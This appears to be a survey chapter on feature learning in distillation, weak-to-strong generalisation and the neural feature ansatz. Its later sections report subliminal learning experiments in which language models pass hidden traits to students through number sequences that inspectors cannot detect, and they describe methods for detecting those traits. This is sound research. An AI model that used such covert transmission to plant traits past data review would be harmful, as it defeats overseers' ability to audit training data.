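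With $k$ classes there are $2k$ features, and each network has learned about $k$ of them. The two networks have learned different features in about half of the classes, so together they have about $3k/2$, or three quarters of the total. After distillation, $F$ still lacks one feature in half of the classes, so it fails on about a quarter of the single-view images. If $\mu$ is again the share of all images that are single-view, the theorem guarantees a test error of at most $0.26\mu$ with probability close to 1, compared with about $0.5\mu$ for either network before distillation.

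This theorem needs an assumption that the theorems on single networks and ensembles do not. The two features of a class must be almost equally strong in multi-view images, so that random initialisation favours each about equally often. If one feature wins with probability $p$, the remaining error is roughly

$$\frac{\mu}{2}\big[p^2+(1-p)^2\big].$$

This is $0.25\mu$ for $p=0.5$ and $0.31\mu$ for $p=0.74$. If the same feature always wins, the teacher has nothing to add.

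According to the theory, self-distillation should give roughly half the gain of distillation from a large ensemble. In the experiments, it gave between 66% and 93% of the ensemble distillation gain. Either the students did not learn everything they could have from the ensembles, or soft labels also help in some other way.

### Shrinking the weak components

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, offer a rival explanation based on kernel regression, where the features are fixed. The kernel splits the training labels into components, each with a strength $d$. A fit with penalty $c$ keeps only the fraction

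$$\frac{d}{c+d}$$

of each component. Self-distillation uses the fitted values as the labels for the next fit, which shrinks every component again. With $c=1$ throughout, two components of different strength shrink as follows:

| Strength | After the first fit | After the second | After the third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 91% | 83% | 75% |
| 0.1 | 9.1% | 0.83% | 0.08% |

A larger penalty in a single fit cannot have this effect. The strong component is 100 times as strong as the weak one, so the fraction of it that a single fit keeps is always less than 100 times the fraction kept of the weak one. After three fits with $c=1$, the fraction kept of the strong component is 1,000 times that of the weak one.

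Holding $c$ fixed is a simplification, because Mobahi and colleagues choose $c$ anew in each round so that the training error equals a set tolerance. As the labels shrink, the penalty has to grow, and eventually a function that is zero everywhere meets the tolerance.

Shrinking the weak components helps if they are mostly noise and hurts if they contain a real feature. Mobahi and colleagues therefore expected a few rounds of self-distillation to improve generalisation and further rounds to reduce it. In their experiments with ResNet and VGG networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, test accuracy rose at first and then declined, while accuracy on the original training labels fell. Stopping ordinary training at the same training loss gave different test accuracies from self-distillation, so self-distillation is not just a form of early stopping.

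The student ends up with more features than its teacher in the multi-view model, but effectively uses fewer in kernel regression. Even where features are fixed, the kernel account does not guarantee an improvement, because extra shrinkage helps only a model whose penalty was too small. In 10 of 13 comparisons by Allen-Zhu and Li with linearised networks and other fixed-feature models, the self-distilled student did worse than the best of ten ordinary models.

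*Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) makes this condition precise. The student is trained on a mixture of the true labels, with weight $1-\xi$, and the teacher's predictions, with weight $\xi$. A student trained only on the teacher's predictions ($\xi=1$) can beat its teacher when the penalty is small, but may do worse when the penalty is too large. With the best mixture, the student always has a lower squared test error than its teacher, except at penalties where a slight change would not affect the teacher's error. The best $\xi$ is positive if a larger penalty would have lowered the teacher's error and negative if a smaller one would have.

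Suppose the teacher's penalty halves a component that contains no noise. With $\xi=-2$, the student's target for this component is $3-2\times\tfrac12=2$ times its true size. The same penalty then halves this target, which restores the correct value. The student improves by moving away from its teacher's predictions. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) similarly writes the student's solution as the ordinary ridge solution multiplied by a matrix. In these models, self-distillation corrects a badly chosen amount of shrinkage without creating features.

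### Tests on image classifiers

Repeating self-distillation is one way to compare the accounts. If every new student added features of its own to those of its teacher, the error in the multi-view model would fall from $\mu/2$ to $\mu/4$, $\mu/8$ and $\mu/16$. Pham, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Self-Distillation*, trained three generations of students on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over three runs. They used two architectures, with and without strong data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), and three different weights for the true labels. These are four of the 12 settings:

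| Network and weight on true labels | Teacher | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, 0.2 | 95.57% | 95.80% | 95.58% | 95.62% |
| ResNet18 with augmentation, 0.2 | 97.15% | 97.24% | 97.39% | 97.44% |
| VGG16, 0.5 | 94.39% | 94.50% | 94.26% | 94.16% |
| VGG16 with augmentation, 0.5 | 96.19% | 96.49% | 96.36% | 96.39% |

Accuracy rose in all three rounds in only two of the 12 settings. Pham and colleagues conclude that the multi-view theory may not be enough to explain self-distillation. But the test is not very sensitive. The theory predicts that the gain halves with each round. First-round gains were at most 0.3 points, so the next gain would be at most 0.15, while the standard deviations between runs were as large as 0.17. Pham and colleagues also kept the network with the highest test accuracy in each round, which makes small differences less reliable.

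The first row is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the second student lost almost all of the first student's gain. This may be because the students trained on soft labels from the beginning. In Theorem 4, the student first learns features from the true labels. Early soft labels may instead draw the student towards its teacher's features before it has found others. Consistent with this, Pham and colleagues found that the logits of successive students became more and more like those of their teachers.

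One proposed explanation is that self-distillation leads to flatter minima, where the loss rises more slowly when the weights change. The trace and largest eigenvalue of the Hessian measure this flatness, and both are smaller at flatter minima. By these measures, the first student in experiments on CIFAR-10 generally reached a flatter minimum than its teacher, but later rounds of self-distillation brought no consistent change in flatness.

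Some of their other results count against this explanation. A training method that deliberately seeks flat minima, sharpness-aware minimisation, ended in sharper minima than self-distillation did. Yet it was more accurate without augmentation, reaching 96.25% with ResNet18, while the best students reached 95.84%. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the most accurate network was slightly sharper than its teacher:

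| ResNet18 on SVHN | Accuracy | Trace of the Hessian |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 95.23% | 198 |
| Round 1 | 95.94% | 206 |
| Round 2 | 95.67% | 99 |
| Round 3 | 95.17% | 272 |

Flatness accompanies some of the gains but does not reliably predict which network will generalise better. The evidence for either older account is also incomplete, because these experiments measured accuracy and curvature but not which features the students had gained or lost.

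### Strong students, weak teachers

In 2023, Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a large pretrained language model on labels from a smaller, weaker one, to imitate a future in which people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. A model at the level of GPT-4, trained on labels from one at the level of GPT-2, recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them, as Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026) recount in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. This result is called weak-to-strong generalisation. Burns and colleagues suggested that fine-tuning makes concepts the student learned in pretraining more prominent.

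*The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* formalises and proves this suggestion. A two-layer network has to predict a reward that is a sum over several tasks, each depending on one hidden direction $\theta_k$ in a $d$-dimensional Gaussian input. For each task, the student's latent knowledge from pretraining is a subspace with only $s$ dimensions that contains $\theta_k$, but pretraining has not identified which direction in that subspace is $\theta_k$. The teacher is a small network that has learned the target task's direction almost exactly and nothing about the other tasks.

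The student produces its own training inputs, nearly all of them within the target task's subspace, and the teacher labels them. If $z$ is the teacher's output, limited to a small range, the student trains on $z\,e^z$. The transformation lowers the target's information exponent from $p$, which is above 2, to 2. Early in training, a neuron's overlap $m$ with the right direction then follows

$$m_{t+1}\approx(1+\eta\,a)\,m_t$$

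for some constant $a$. For neurons where $a$ is positive, SGD amplifies a small initial overlap exponentially. This overlap is about $1/\sqrt s$, larger than the $1/\sqrt d$ of a random start in the full space.

The student needs on the order of $s^{3/2}$ examples, or about 1,400 for $s=128$. Fine-tuning the same network on true labels, with inputs spread over all $d$ dimensions, needs about $d^{p/2}s^{(p-2)/2}$ examples, or about 130 million for $d=1{,}024$ and $p=4$. Both figures omit constants and logarithmic factors.

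A simulation with these dimensions used two tasks whose directions were partly similar (a dot product of 0.3). After 10,000 steps on the weak teacher's labels, the target task's neurons that started favourably had an overlap of about 0.95 with the right direction, and the other task's neurons had kept their own direction. With true labels, the target neurons had not converged after 20 million steps, and the other task's neurons had drifted towards the target direction. The two methods also used different inputs, so the comparison doesn't show that a weak teacher's labels are better than correct ones.

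The theorem requires the teacher's errors and the share of inputs from other tasks to be at most about $1/\sqrt s$, which is 0.09 here. The target function must be even, meaning it gives the same value for $z$ and $-z$. The other tasks must have more neurons than the target task, or count for less in the reward, to keep the student from forgetting them.

Even under these conditions, the theorem does not guarantee that the student is more accurate than the teacher on the teacher's own task, because the bound on the student's error in that task's direction is never below the teacher's error. The student surpasses its teacher in the sense that it learns the target task and retains the others. This explains how weak labels can bring out latent features, but not the higher accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed on the same task. The proof also covers only the training of the hidden units,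 not the output weights.

### Learning a feature the teacher lacks

A student can become more accurate than its teacher on the same task if some examples contain both a feature the teacher can use and one it cannot. Oh, Song and Yun (2025) prove this in *From Linear to Nonlinear* for artificial images that contain an easy feature, a hard feature, or both. The hard feature appears with a positive or negative sign in either class, so a linear teacher cannot use it, but a two-layer ReLU student can use it by assigning different hidden units to the two signs.

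In their simulation, 40% of images had only the easy feature, 30% only the hard one and 30% both. The teacher did no better than chance on images with only the hard feature, which limited its accuracy to about 85%. But it correctly labelled the images with both features by using the easy one. Those images paired the hard feature with correct labels, so the student could learn it from them. In Hara and Hino's model, by contrast, the factor missing from the teacher never affected the student's targets.

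This mechanism doesn't require pretraining, but the student needs enough images that contain both features. The teacher guesses on images with only the hard feature and gets half of them wrong, so about 15% of all its labels are wrong.

### When the student copies the errors

With too little data, the student of Oh and colleagues fits the teacher's labels by memorising noise and learns too little of the hard feature. Whether this happens depends on

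$$\frac{n\,p_b^2\,\|\nu\|^4}{\sigma^4 d},$$

where $n$ is the number of images that the teacher has labelled, $p_b$ the share with both features, $\|\nu\|$ the strength of the hard feature and $\sigma$ the noise level. This is the condition for harmless memorisation in ordinary ReLU networks, with an extra factor for the share of useful images. Above one constant the student learns the hard feature and its test error becomes small. Below another, the error stays above a fixed fraction of the share of hard-only images. In the simulation, the expression was about 0.5 for 75 images and 13.5 for 2,000. The student fitted its labels perfectly with 75 images but was only about as accurate as its teacher on new ones. With 2,000 it did better than the teacher.

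With 20,000 images, the student at first reached nearly perfect test accuracy while still disagreeing with the teacher's wrong labels. Further training reduced its accuracy to about the teacher's level. Oh and colleagues prove the early success but not the later decline. They attribute the decline to the wrongly labelled images, whose gradients stay large and push the student to unlearn the hard feature, while the gradients from correctly labelled images soon become small. Burns and colleagues had also found that stopping early helped on some language tasks.

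An experiment with handwritten digits gave similar but noisier results. Each image combined two digits that were both even or both odd, and the student had to say which. Oh and colleagues made the digits 4 to 9 very faint to serve as the hard features. With 500 teacher-labelled images, the student was 1.4 points less accurate than its teacher. It was 2.4 points more accurate with 1,000 images and 0.7 points more accurate with 2,500. The students' accuracies had standard deviations of 1.2 to 4 points over five runs, so the decline in the student's advantage after 1,000 images is uncertain.

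Zeinalpour and Najafi show that even in linear regression, too many labels from the teacher can erase the student's advantage. Their teacher and student are both linear models with $p$ weights, trained to convergence without a penalty. If the student is trained on the teacher's predictions for at least $p$ new inputs, it reproduces the teacher exactly, including its errors. With fewer inputs, it can recover only the part of the teacher's weights that lies in the directions those inputs span. When the inputs vary much more in some directions than in others, that part may contain more of the signal than of the noise. The student then outperforms the teacher, even though all its labels come from the teacher.

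A student can greatly outperform its teacher even when neither network's features change during training. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) studies teachers and wider students with fixed random features. For certain simple targets and a suitable stopping time, the student's error is proportional to the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. A student's higher accuracy therefore does not show that it has learned a feature its teacher lacks. Better evidence would be success on examples where that feature is the only clue, such as the hard-only images of Oh and colleagues.

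## Can a student acquire features that its training data does not show?

A student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data with no visible connection to that trait. Cloud, Le and colleagues reported this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a copy of the original model on those numbers, without the instruction, and the copy came to prefer owls too. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the effect was reliable in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models and also appeared in Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model.

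### Cats in numbers, digits in noise

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B with a teacher that preferred cats. A student was fine-tuned on the teacher's number sequences, which contained no references to animals, and then gave 2,000 answers to questions about its favourite animal. It chose cats in 91.1% of them, compared with 3.1% for the original model. A control student, trained on numbers from an unbiased teacher, chose cats in 2.9%, so the preference depends on the numbers coming from the biased teacher.

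Cloud and colleagues also designed a version for a small image classifier. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. The network has ten outputs for the ten digits and three auxiliary outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns from 50,000 labelled pictures of handwritten digits, and its loss uses only the digit outputs. The student starts with the same initial weights as the teacher and learns to match the teacher's auxiliary outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. Its training data contains no digits, labels or digit outputs from the teacher. The students classified 55.28% of test digits correctly on average, compared with about 10% for guessing, and individual results ranged from 26% to 76%.

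Li and colleagues ran these controls on a network with one hidden layer:

| Student | Accuracy on digits |
|---|---|
| Same initial weights as the teacher | 75.16% |
| Different initial weights | 9.52% |
| No distillation | 8.37% |
| Same initial weights, only the auxiliary output weights trained | 8.37% |
| Same initial weights, only the hidden layer trained | 73.11% |

The student in the last row kept its random output weights, so its hidden units must have learned features that distinguish digits, even though its training images contained no digits.

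### Why the student moves towards its teacher

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that explains part of this result. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, derive it for a linearised network. Let $\theta_0$ be the initial weights that teacher and student share, and $\Delta_T$ the change in the teacher's weights during its training. The matrix $J$ contains the gradients at $\theta_0$ of every output that the student has to match, on every training input. The teacher's training has changed these outputs by $J\Delta_T$. If the student's weights change by $\delta$, its outputs change by $J\delta$, so its loss is

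$$\tfrac12\,\|J\delta-J\Delta_T\|^2.$$

At $\delta=0$ the gradient of this loss is $-J^{\top}J\Delta_T$. The student's first step is therefore

$$\Delta_S=\eta\,J^{\top}J\,\Delta_T,\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta_T\cdot\Delta_S=\eta\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ \ge\ 0.$$

For example, suppose a model has two weights, the teacher's weights have changed by $(2,1)$, and the student matches one output whose gradient is $(1,1)$. The teacher's output has risen by 3. With $\eta=0.1$, the student's weights change by $(0.3,0.3)$, and the inner product of this change with the teacher's is 0.9.

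If the teacher took one small gradient step on a loss $L$, then $\Delta_T=-\varepsilon\nabla L(\theta_0)$. To first order, the student's step changes the same loss by

$$\nabla L(\theta_0)\cdot\Delta_S=-\frac{\eta}{\varepsilon}\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2\ \le\ 0.$$

The student's loss on the teacher's task therefore does not rise, whatever the task or the student's training inputs. However, an individual output can change in opposite directions in the two models. In the example, an output with gradient $(1,-1.5)$ rises by 0.5 in the teacher and falls by 0.15 in the student.

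The same algebra shows how knowledge about digits can pass through noise. Suppose the teacher took its step on a single picture. Let $A$ contain the gradients of the digit logits on that picture, and let $g$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to those logits, so that $\Delta_T=-\varepsilon A^{\top}g$. The student's digit logits for the picture then change by

$$A\,\Delta_S=-\eta\,\varepsilon\,(AJ^{\top})(AJ^{\top})^{\top}g,$$

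which cannot raise the loss to first order. The matrix $AJ^{\top}$ is the NTK between the digit outputs on the picture and the auxiliary outputs on the noise. It is zero if those outputs have no trainable weights in common, which is why training only the auxiliary output weights achieves nothing.

The argument fails if the student and teacher start from different weights. The student's error then includes the difference between two unrelated random networks, and its gradients are no longer the ones that relate the teacher's outputs to $\Delta_T$.

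### Small pushes over many steps

The theorem puts no lower limit on the effect, which is zero if the teacher's training did not change the outputs that the student matches. The effect also depends on the inputs, because $J$ does. Li and colleagues found that the student learned more about digits from noise images than from real pictures of digits, and little or nothing from images of a single constant value. They suggest that this is because noise engages more of the network's weights. In their language model, random numbers passed on the preference for cats at a rate of 90.8%, compared with 34.3% for answers to medical questions.

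The theorem also covers only the student's first step, because the gradients change as soon as the weights do. Kitkana and Arora therefore measured the cosine between the distillation gradient and the gradient for classifying digits throughout training. It was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. When they removed the part of each update that agreed with the digit gradient, accuracy on digits fell from 55.28% to 10.14%, while the student matched the auxiliary outputs as well as before. In this network, the whole effect evidently comes from a very weak alignment between the gradients that persists over many steps.

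Shared initial weights do not guarantee that the push toward the teacher persists. As Brockers and colleagues widened the last hidden layer of both teacher and student, the student's accuracy first rose and then collapsed. In very wide networks, noise in the gradients changed the student's auxiliary output weights so much that they no longer matched the teacher's.

### Are shared initial weights necessary?

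The theorem shows that shared initial weights are enough for a first step in the right direction, but not that they are necessary. Brockers and colleagues gave the student new random hidden layers, so that it shared only the output weights with the teacher. With enough auxiliary outputs, the student still learned to classify digits, even when it was a convolutional network and the teacher was not. Each auxiliary output is a fixed random combination of the teacher's last hidden activations. A student that matches many of these combinations has to reproduce the activations, and the shared digit weights can then convert them into digit predictions. Accuracy fell to chance when the student had different digit weights.

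Hadley and Gultepe (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* that language models must share initial weights for this to happen. They think the link between owls and certain numbers is an accident of the model's weights, so only a student with the same accidental link can pick up a preference for owls from the numbers. To test this, they added random noise to the weights of Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B and used each noisy model as both teacher and student. If the links were meaningful, noise should weaken them. Instead, the noise made the shift in preference 1.9 times as large in Gemma and 1.3 times as large in Llama. This is good evidence that accidental links can carry a preference. But teacher and student always came from the same model, so the experiment did not test whether they need to share initial weights.

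Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, tested it directly with small language models. They fine-tuned teachers to prefer an animal, had them generate number sequences, and trained students on the sequences across many combinations of settings. They then counted the students that gave the teacher's animal a higher probability than any control student did:

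| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among those students, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different initial weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 |
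| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo, different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

Every row has far more successes than chance would produce, so none of these shared properties is necessary for transfer. However, the gains between different models are small, and the medians exclude students that did not beat the controls. In Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often required long training that also made the student worse at predicting ordinary text.

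Part of the disagreement is about what "initial weights" means. Hadley and Gultepe's students start with all the pretrained weights of their teacher's model. Tang and colleagues use the term for the random weights before pretraining. Two models that share those random weights but are pretrained on their text in a different order already have different weights when distillation begins, so the theorem does not apply to them.

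The two studies also differ in sensitivity. Hadley and Gultepe count how often a model names the animal, while Tang and colleagues measure the animal's probability directly over thousands of runs. With 2,000 answers per model, the difference between two rates near 3% has a random error of about 0.6 percentage points, so counting could easily miss a gain of 0.8 points.

### Accidental or learned links?

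If the links between a model's traits and the numbers it writes are pure accidents, training on those numbers should transfer nothing between separately trained models. If models learn the links from text, transfer should also occur between models with similar training text. For example, a model that loves cats might write the number nine more often because people say that cats have nine lives. Tang and colleagues' results rule out accident as the complete explanation, but the large advantage of identical models in Pythia suggests that much of the signal is specific to one set of weights. In OLMo, shared text mattered at least as much as shared initial weights. Models with the same text but different initial weights gained 3.4 points, and those with the same initial weights but different text gained 2.1.

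Tang and colleagues also replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn independently at the same frequencies. Training on these numbers preserved 40 to 92% of the transfer between identical Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in OLMo. Number frequencies can therefore carry much of the signal in some models, while order or context matters more in others.

Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students often acquire a related trait more strongly than the teacher's. For instance, a teacher that preferred emerald could raise the student's probability for "green" more than for "emerald". In 75% of 900 comparisons, some other trait gained more than the teacher's. Related traits also formed similar groups in five different models. These results are evidence against Hadley and Gultepe's suggestion that similar traits need not leave similar traces in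 the numbers. The traces may still have no meaning, because a model may represent emerald and green similarly and connect both to the same arbitrary numbers.

Soft labels can carry a more obvious signal. Tang and colleagues also trained students on a teacher's next-token probabilities for ordinary text that did not mention the animal. The preference passed between different models about as readily as between identical ones. But a teacher with a preference for bears gives "bear" a slightly higher probability even where the word does not appear, much as an ensemble can give "cat" a small probability when classifying a car. When the loss used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, leaving out animal names greatly reduced the transfer, and almost eliminated it between two Pythia models of different sizes.

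### New features or stronger old ones?

A language model already has a feature for cats, so a student that comes to prefer them need not have learned a new feature. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained students of a model that processes both text and images. They trained the students only on number sequences, then showed them pictures unrelated to the teacher's trait. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of these pictures had moved towards those of pictures showing the trait. For animals and colours, the shift averaged 5% of the distance between the representations of the two kinds of picture. The shift was about as large whether the teacher loved or hated the trait, so these students had acquired the topic rather than the teacher's attitude towards it.

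Adding one constant vector to the original model's activations reproduced the shift and even exceeded it, so subliminal learning in this case mostly raises the activity of an existing feature on every input. By contrast, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that a digit-classifying student that could change only its additive constants stayed close to chance accuracy.

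Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, tested whether a language model can acquire a skill that it lacks. They generated a small neural network with random weights and used 50,000 examples to train a teacher model to predict the network's four outputs from its four inputs. The teacher then continued lists of words and answered general questions. Dubiński and colleagues removed any text that contained digits or words used in the original task, and trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for the remaining tokens.

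The student's predictions explained 38% of the variation in the random network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. A linear formula fitted directly to the 50,000 examples explained 27%, so the student had learned some of the nonlinear part. It could not have learned the function in pretraining, and the function has no meaningful connection with the words, so it was most likely transmitted through accidental links in the shared weights. The effect was weaker with two other random networks. A student trained on the teacher's sampled words instead of its probabilities learned to answer with four whole numbers, but its predictions explained none of the variation.

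### What reading the data cannot settle

The same kind of text can affect two students differently. Dubiński and colleagues taught a Qwen model to count letters and collected its answers to unrelated questions. Training another copy of the Qwen model on these answers raised its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to as much as 59.8%. A Nemotron model trained on a Qwen teacher's answers reached 9.5%, about the same as its control's 9.3%, although it could learn to count letters from direct examples. An inspector could not tell from the text alone which student would improve. Measuring test error on held-out answers from the same teacher would not help either, because those answers don't test letter counting.

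Researchers can detect some hidden traits by using the model itself. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction that would make the model most likely to produce a set of number sequences. In 18 of 20 runs, the instruction they found named the teacher's favourite animal. When another language model proposed the instructions instead, given examples of the numbers and the scores of its earlier attempts, it did not name the animal in any of 20 runs.

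Their method also recovered the animal from number sequences that had not changed the students' preferences. Some of these students acquired the preference when Hu and colleagues changed the training procedure, for example by training only the weights that turn tokens into the model's first activations. Whether a student learns a hidden trait therefore depends on how it is trained as well as on what its data contain.

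## Can learned features be measured, and do they predict accuracy on new data?

Researchers can look for a network's features in its activations, as with the interaction tensor, or in its answers. They can also use input gradients, which measure how much the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. *Mechanism for feature learning in neural networks and backpropagation-free machine learning models* (Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues, 2024) proposed a rule that links these gradients to the network's weights.

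### Features in the input gradients

Let $W$ be the weight matrix of a network's first layer, with one row per hidden unit. The matrix $W^{\top}W$ has one row and one column per input. Each diagonal entry is the sum of the squared weights on one input, and the other entries show which inputs the hidden units combine. Renumbering the hidden units doesn't change $W^{\top}W$, so it can be used to compare two networks without matching their units first.

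According to the neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess), training leads to

$$W^{\top}W\ \propto\ \mathrm{AGOP}^{\,s},\qquad \mathrm{AGOP}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla f(x_i)\,\nabla f(x_i)^{\top}.$$

Here $\nabla f(x_i)$ is the gradient of the trained network's output with respect to the input $x_i$, and $s$ is a positive exponent. The average gradient outer product (AGOP) is large in the directions where changing the input affects the output most. For a later layer, the gradient is with respect to that layer's input.

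The linear network that scores cats and dogs from pointed and floppy ears has two inputs. After training it multiplies its input by $\Sigma$, so its gradients are the same everywhere:

$$\mathrm{AGOP}=\Sigma^{\top}\Sigma=\begin{pmatrix}8.5&7.5\\7.5&8.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad W^{\top}W=\begin{pmatrix}2.5&1.5\\1.5&2.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first matrix has strengths 16 and 1 for the two components, and the second has 4 and 1. The second is exactly the square root of the first, so the ansatz holds with $s=\tfrac12$. In a deep linear network with $L$ layers, the exponent must be $1/L$, so it depends on the architecture.

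The ansatz holds in this example because each component has equal input and output weights, $a=b$. If the weak component had $a=2$ and $b=0.5$, the product would still be 1, so the network would compute the same function and have the same AGOP. But both strengths in $W^{\top}W$ would be 4, and the ansatz would fail. Gradient descent with very small steps keeps $a^2-b^2$ constant, so this imbalance would persist. Small initial weights make the imbalance negligible from the start, and weight decay of strength $\lambda$ shrinks it in proportion to $e^{-2\lambda t}$.

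*Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) reports experiments that fit this picture. The two sides of the ansatz correlated more strongly in networks that started near zero. In *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an analysis by Nyström in which gradient descent alone does not align the two matrices in nonlinear networks. They argue that SGD noise can supply a similar aligning force, although their theorem concerns the evolving NTK, not $W^{\top}W$.

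### Learning features without a network

A stronger test of the ansatz is to build features with it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this with the recursive feature machine, which needs no backpropagation, the layer-by-layer calculation of gradients that networks use for training. The method starts with a fixed kernel and repeats three steps:

1. Fit the training labels by kernel regression, measuring similarity between $Wx$ and $Wx'$. At first $W$ leaves the inputs unchanged.
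2. Compute the AGOP of the fitted function.
3. Set $W=\mathrm{AGOP}^{\,s/2}$, so that $W^{\top}W$ satisfies the ansatz.

Suppose the label depends only on the first of two inputs, but noise makes the first fit vary a little with the second as well. If the average squared slopes are 1 and 0.04 and the other entries are zero, then with $s=1$ the new $W$ shrinks the second input to a fifth of its size. Points that differ only in that input now count as more similar, so the next fit depends on it less.

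*FACT* (Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with ordinary kernel regression on 120 tabular data sets. Average test accuracy was 85.10% with the method and 83.71% with kernel regression. The method also found the relevant inputs in parity problems with 50 inputs, using 500 examples when the label depended on two inputs and 50,000 when it depended on four.

On addition modulo 61, the method trained on half of the number pairs and reached 100% accuracy on the other half. The improvement came late, as in grokking, so grokking does not require a neural network. The learned matrices consisted of blocks in which each row was the previous one shifted by one place. The eigenvectors of such blocks are waves, the same kind of feature that Kunin and colleagues derived for networks trained on this task.

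### A condition that holds when training stops

Boix-Adsera and colleagues also derived a replacement for the ansatz that needs no guess. They assume that training includes weight decay of strength $\lambda$ and has reached a point where the gradient is zero. Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the loss on example $i$ with respect to the layer's output $Wx_i$. A zero gradient for $W$ means

$$\lambda W+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i\,x_i^{\top}=0.$$

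Multiplying from the left by $W^{\top}$ turns $g_i$ into $\nabla_x\ell_i$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's input. Rearranging gives the Features at Convergence Theorem, or FACT:

$$W^{\top}W=-\frac{1}{n\lambda}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_x\ell_i\;x_i^{\top}.$$

In the cat and dog network with $\lambda=0.1$, the strong component ends at $u=3.9$ instead of 4. The right-hand side for this component is $u(s-u)/\lambda$, where $s$ is now the component's true strength. Its value is $3.9\times0.1/0.1=3.9$, which equals $a^2$. The small remaining error balances the weight decay and contains enough information to recover the weights.

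The table gives correlations with $W^{\top}W$ for the first layer of trained ReLU networks. Because training only came close to a zero gradient, the right-hand side of the theorem was not exactly symmetric, so Boix-Adsera and colleagues also tested a symmetric version.

| Training data | Theorem | Theorem, symmetric version | Ansatz, $s=\tfrac12$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 handwritten digits | 0.890 | 0.956 | 0.899 |
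| 60,000 handwritten digits | 0.999 | 1.000 | 0.909 |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.001 | 0.830 | 0.929 | 0.793 |
| CIFAR-10, weight decay 0.0001 | 0.896 | 0.943 | 0.722 |

The ansatz is usually approximately correct because the two matrices have a similar structure. For a common family of kernels, both are sums over the same pairs of training examples, and they differ only in how the weight on each pair depends on the similarity between its two examples. In the modular addition task, the two sets of weights were almost proportional.

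The AGOP can also be very different from $W^{\top}W$. Boix-Adsera and colleagues constructed data with four inputs and the target $0.02\,x_1x_2+x_3x_4$. All but about one in 100,000 examples are the same point, (1, 1, 0, 0), where the gradient of the target is (0.02, 0.02, 0, 0). The AGOP therefore consists almost entirely of the first two inputs, while the network needs much larger weights on the other two to get the rare examples right. In a trained network, the cosine similarity with $W^{\top}W$ was 0.994 for the theorem's matrix and below 0.068 for the AGOP. These data are contrived, but the AGOP of any network gives little weight to a feature that matters on few training examples, and such a feature may matter a great deal after a distribution shift.

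The theorem does not describe how features develop, because on CIFAR-10 its two sides correlated poorly for most of training and matched only near the end. It also holds wherever the gradient is zero, including for a network that has memorised random labels. Researchers can use both rules to find out what a network responds to, such as whether it relies on the digit or the photograph in MNIST-CIFAR, but not to estimate its accuracy on new data.

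### Estimating test error without labels

The disagreement between two trained networks does give such an estimate. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues proved that the two quantities are equal on average under a condition on calibration. Let $h_k(x)$ be the share of networks, over all random seeds, that give input $x$ the label $k$, and let $y$ be the correct label. Then

$$\text{disagreement}=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\sum_k h_k(x)^2\Big],\qquad \text{test error}=\mathbb{E}\big[1-h_y(x)\big].$$

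The condition, called class-aggregated calibration, applies to all pairs of an input and a possible label. Among the pairs where a fraction $q$ of the networks choose the label, the label must be correct in a fraction $q$ of cases. Each of these pairs then contributes $q^2$ on average to both expressions, so the two are equal.

Suppose, for every picture in a set of cats and dogs, 80% of networks choose one label and 20% choose the other. Two networks picked at random disagree on 32% of the pictures on average. If the majority is right on 80% of the pictures, the average test error is $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8$, which is also 32%. But if the majority is right on 60%, the test error is 44%, while the disagreement is still 32%.

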